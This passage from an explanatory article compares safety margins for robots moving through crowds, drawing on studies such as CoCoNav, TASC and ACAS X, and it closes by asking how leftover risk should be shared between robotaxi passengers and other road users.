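This is a good argument for collecting errors among uncooperative people, at least in sparse crowds. Yao and colleagues simulated 20 people in 144 square metres, less than half the density at which the non-cooperative planner in the Caltech cafeteria became unsafe in most runs. In denser crowds, a robot may have to rely on some cooperation, as planners based on interacting Gaussian processes do.

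### Giving the planner a way out

A planner that treats its safety margins as hard constraints may find no path through a dense crowd. With soft constraints, entering a margin only adds a penalty, so the planner always returns a path, although that path may be dangerous.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each path before the robot follows it. The planner proposes a path using soft constraints, and a separate program tests whether that path stays outside the adaptive margins. If the path fails, the program tests a short list of backup manoeuvres, which include holding still, slowing down, and braking while going straight or turning. It chooses among those that pass, favouring more clearance and smoother movement. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway, and the program records that no action was verified.

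With those records included, the guarantee is that, in the long run, the share of moments when the robot gets too close to someone is at most the allowed miss rate plus the share when no action passed the check or the tracker had lost a relevant person. If no action passes a fifth of the time, a 10 percent limit becomes at least 30 percent. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the crowds where it matters most.

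Guo and colleagues simulated a robot facing eight oncoming pedestrians. A planner that used adaptive margins as hard constraints averaged 102 seconds and never reached the goal in time. Their own planner averaged 39 seconds, reached the goal in time in 90 percent of runs and had no collisions. In another test, they compared versions of their planner. With penalties so high that they acted almost like hard constraints, the robot took 47 seconds and its closest approach to anyone averaged 65 centimetres. With soft constraints alone, it took 27 seconds and the average closest approach fell to 52 centimetres. Adding the check increased that distance by four centimetres, to 56, and the travel time by two seconds, to 29.

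These experiments were small, with ten runs per setting. A robot with a true collision rate of 26 percent would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing ten runs without a collision. A run also counted as a success if the robot arrived in time, even if it had a collision. In one test, the robot arrived in time in every run but had a collision in 20 percent of them. With the more cautious planner, it arrived in time in 20 percent of runs and had a collision in 10 percent.

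Sun, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation*, instead use software that learns to estimate the risk at possible next positions and discards estimates that are too uncertain. The table gives simulation results from these studies. It is only useful for comparing planners within the same test, because the crowds, distances and time limits differ between tests.

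| Simulated test | Planner | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people who react to the robot | Huang and colleagues | 98% | not separate | 11.1 s |
| | Fixed conformal margins | 99% | not separate | 11.4 s |
| | ORCA | 99% | not separate | 17.5 s |
| 20 people who ignore the robot | Yao and colleagues | 97% | 3% | 17.5 s |
| | Same network, no margins | 93% | 7% | 12.9 s |
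| | CrowdNav++, an earlier learned planner | 86% | 14% | 15.0 s |
| Crowd cutting across the route | Li and colleagues | 78% | 21% | 17.4 s |
| | Yao and colleagues' planner | 71% | 27% | 18.8 s |
| | ORCA | 16% | 30% | 39.1 s |
| 8 oncoming people | Guo and colleagues | 90% | 0% | 39.4 s |
| | MPPI, which samples many paths | 80% | 10% | 36.8 s |
| 5 to 30 people unaware of the robot | Sun and colleagues | 81% | not given | 35.7 s |
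| | Same approach, hand-written risk rules | 74% | not given | 34.0 s |
| | ORCA | 50% | not given | 39.5 s |

Yao and colleagues' results show most clearly how extra caution trades speed for safety. Giving the network the margins as information cut collisions from 7.3 to 5.9 percent. Adding a limit on how far the robot could intrude into them cut collisions to 2.9 percent, but trips took 36 percent longer than with no margins.

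A robot that collides less often can still get in pedestrians' way more. In their standard test, Li and colleagues' robot had a slightly lower collision rate than Yao and colleagues' planner (2.2 percent against 2.7), but it spent more of its time in places where people were about to walk (4.3 percent against 3.1). Four of the five teams also ran their software on a real robot, but none reports a collision rate from those trials.

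A car needs graded responses even more than a slow robot does, because the threshold rule justifies easing off at a lower risk than it does hard braking. The backup check would also have to cover following traffic, because a manoeuvre that keeps clear of a pedestrian ahead may still cause a motorcyclist to hit the car from behind.

### How ACAS X weighs alerts against collisions

Aircraft designers have included the drawbacks of precautions in the objective they optimize. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) sets out a way to compute such advice by optimization. This work led to ACAS X, a new family of systems that treats collision avoidance as a Markov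 decision process, as *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains.

The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and a smaller one to an alert. The software works backwards from possible encounters to find the expected penalty for each piece of advice, including giving none for now. In flight, it weights those penalties by how likely each possible position and speed is, then picks the advice with the lowest expected penalty. It can therefore allow for uncertain measurements without treating the other aircraft as closer than it probably is.

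An invented example shows how waiting can reduce alerts without adding risk. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.001. Alerting immediately leaves a collision risk of 0.0002, for an expected penalty of 0.0012. If the system waits five seconds, 80 percent of encounters turn out to be harmless. It alerts late in the other 20 percent, where the collision risk is then 0.001. The overall risk is still 0.0002, but the system gives a fifth as many alerts and the expected penalty falls to 0.0004. If the risk after a late alert were 0.01 instead, waiting would have an expected penalty of 0.0022, so the system would alert immediately.

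*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) explains that TCAS has substantially reduced the risk of mid-air collisions, but that its logic is difficult to modify. Studies comparing TCAS with the newer ACAS X, mainly by simulation, found that ACAS X had a 59 percent lower risk of mid-air collision and gave 25 percent fewer unnecessary disruptive alerts. The airliner version gave about 60 percent fewer alerts overall. Designers can improve safety and reduce alarms at the same time when the older system leaves room to improve both. Once that room is gone, they have to trade one against the other.

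The simulated benefit depends partly on how pilots respond. Later simulations that varied sensor errors and pilot behaviour often gave higher risk estimates than the conventional method, and the difference was larger for the airliner version of ACAS X than for TCAS II. The airliner version also alerts in 85 percent of very close encounters, compared with 97 percent for TCAS II, though the encounters it leaves out involve aircraft closing very slowly.

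A car's designer could use the same approach but would need to vary the penalty for braking. It should depend on who is behind the car, how close they are and how fast they're going, and it should be higher if the stop blocks an ambulance. These penalties are hard to estimate from crash data, but leaving one out is the same as setting it to zero.

### Testing a range of margins

Even a carefully calculated margin needs testing against larger and smaller ones. An engineer can run the same situations with no added margin, then with gradually larger ones, and plot how the margin affects harm to the system and its users, harm to everyone else, and time stalled. *HiCrowd* measures stalling as the share of time steps in which the robot's speed is zero. The engineer should also record where the robot stops, since blocking a doorway can do more harm than standing against a wall for the same length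 of time.

Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, ran a sweep of this kind in simulation. They gave a trained robot a rule that stopped its forward motion whenever it might touch someone within a set time, calculated from the distance between them and how fast it was shrinking. They ran 10,000 trips for each number of pedestrians in a ten-metre-square room. Each cell shows the share of trips that ended in a collision with a pedestrian, then the share that ran out of time.

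| Robot stops if contact could come within | 5 pedestrians | 7 pedestrians | 10 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping rule | 4.5%, 0.3% | 8.6%, 0.3% | 17.4%, 0.4% |
| 0.5 s | 3.8%, 0.3% | 7.7%, 0.4% | 16.4%, 0.5% |
| 1.0 s | 4.1%, 0.4% | 8.7%, 0.6% | 19.8%, 0.9% |
| 1.5 s | 5.2%, 0.7% | 11.2%, 1.5% | 25.2%, 4.1% |
| 2.0 s | 5.7%, 2.4% | 14.4%, 6.7% | 30.9%, 14.0% |

A little extra caution helped slightly, but a lot made things worse. The half-second rule did best at every density, but using a longer one became riskier as the crowd grew. A one-second rule still helped slightly with five pedestrians, made no real difference with seven, and added collisions with ten.

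The extra collisions happened because simulated pedestrians walked into the stopped robot. They could steer around it but never slowed down for it. Malmir and colleagues expect a temporary stop to be the safer failure among real people, so we can't use the table to choose the right setting for a hospital corridor. It does show that a designer can't assume more stopping means fewer collisions.

Yao and colleagues found the opposite trend when they retrained their robot with different limits on how much it could intrude into the margins around people. From the loosest limit to the strictest, collisions fell from 6.2 to 2.8 percent, while the average trip rose from 13.0 to 18.5 seconds. Almost no trips ran out of time. Their robot could move sideways and had learned to take longer routes, whereas the rule in the other study could only make the robot stop, and that robot had trained without the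 rule. The simulators also differed, but this difference in how the robots could respond probably explains much of the contrast. The best margin is smaller for a robot that stops in people's way than for one that can take a safe detour.

Crowd density matters because more people leave less floor for the margin around each one. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a simulated factory robot tried to stay 1.2 metres from everyone. Above about one person per 60 square metres, it could no longer find a route with that much clearance, so it passed closer to people to keep moving. At 50 people it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. A better planner can handle denser crowds, but *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) still reports collisions in 12 percent of runs among 30 people who didn't yield. Zhang and colleagues point out that many demonstrations in dense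 crowds don't report controlled densities, so nobody can tell at what density their settings stop working.

The best margin also depends on the estimator. If its predictions are too confident, the system needs extra room. If they are already too cautious, as Shah and colleagues concluded about theirs, the system may do better with less. An engineer who installs better prediction software therefore has to repeat the sweep, because the old margin was chosen to suit the old software's errors.

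In a sweep, an engineer needs about 3,800 runs at each setting to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 3 percent collision rate from a 2 percent one. The engineer should then test the chosen setting in new situations, because the best of many results is often partly luck. Sometimes no setting is acceptable. With ten pedestrians, the robot still collided on one trip in six under the best rule in the table. A designer who expects similar results with real people should keep the robot out until the crowd thins.

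### Who should bear the remaining risk?

The best margin may differ from one curve to another. Suppose that, over the same distance, a narrow margin leads to nine injuries among a robotaxi's passengers and four among other people. A wide margin leads to three injuries among passengers and six among other people, because it prevents frontal crashes but causes more vehicles to hit the car from behind. The wide margin reduces total injuries from thirteen to nine, but two more people outside the car get hurt.

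The case for protecting outsiders first is that passengers chose the ride and benefit from it, while the motorcyclist behind them has no such choice or benefit. Outsiders also can't inspect the software or decline to share the road with it. Because the passengers are its customers, the company is likely to shift the margin in their favour over time unless a rule prevents it.

The case for minimizing total harm is that the narrow margin injures six more passengers to spare two other people. A child whose parents called the robotaxi didn't choose the risk any more than the motorcyclist did. Many people are also passengers one day and cyclists the next. If they didn't know which they would be in a crash, they would have good reason to prefer nine injuries to thirteen. This argument is weaker for someone who cycles and never takes a robotaxi.

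Putting outsiders first doesn't always settle the choice either, because outsiders can have opposing interests. Braking earlier may protect a pedestrian in front but endanger a cyclist behind, and neither agreed to the risk. The designer then still has to compare the harms.

The most defensible rule is to minimise total harm, provided that no group of outsiders faces more risk than it would from the human-driven traffic that the system replaces. Under this rule, the wide margin is acceptable if human drivers would have injured seven outsiders over the same distance, but not if they would have injured five, even if the only alternative is the narrow margin, which causes four more injuries in total. To avoid those extra injuries, the designer should look hard for a setting between the two, or for gentler braking that helps people both inside and outside the car. A regulator should set the limit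 for outsiders, since the company hears mainly from the people inside.
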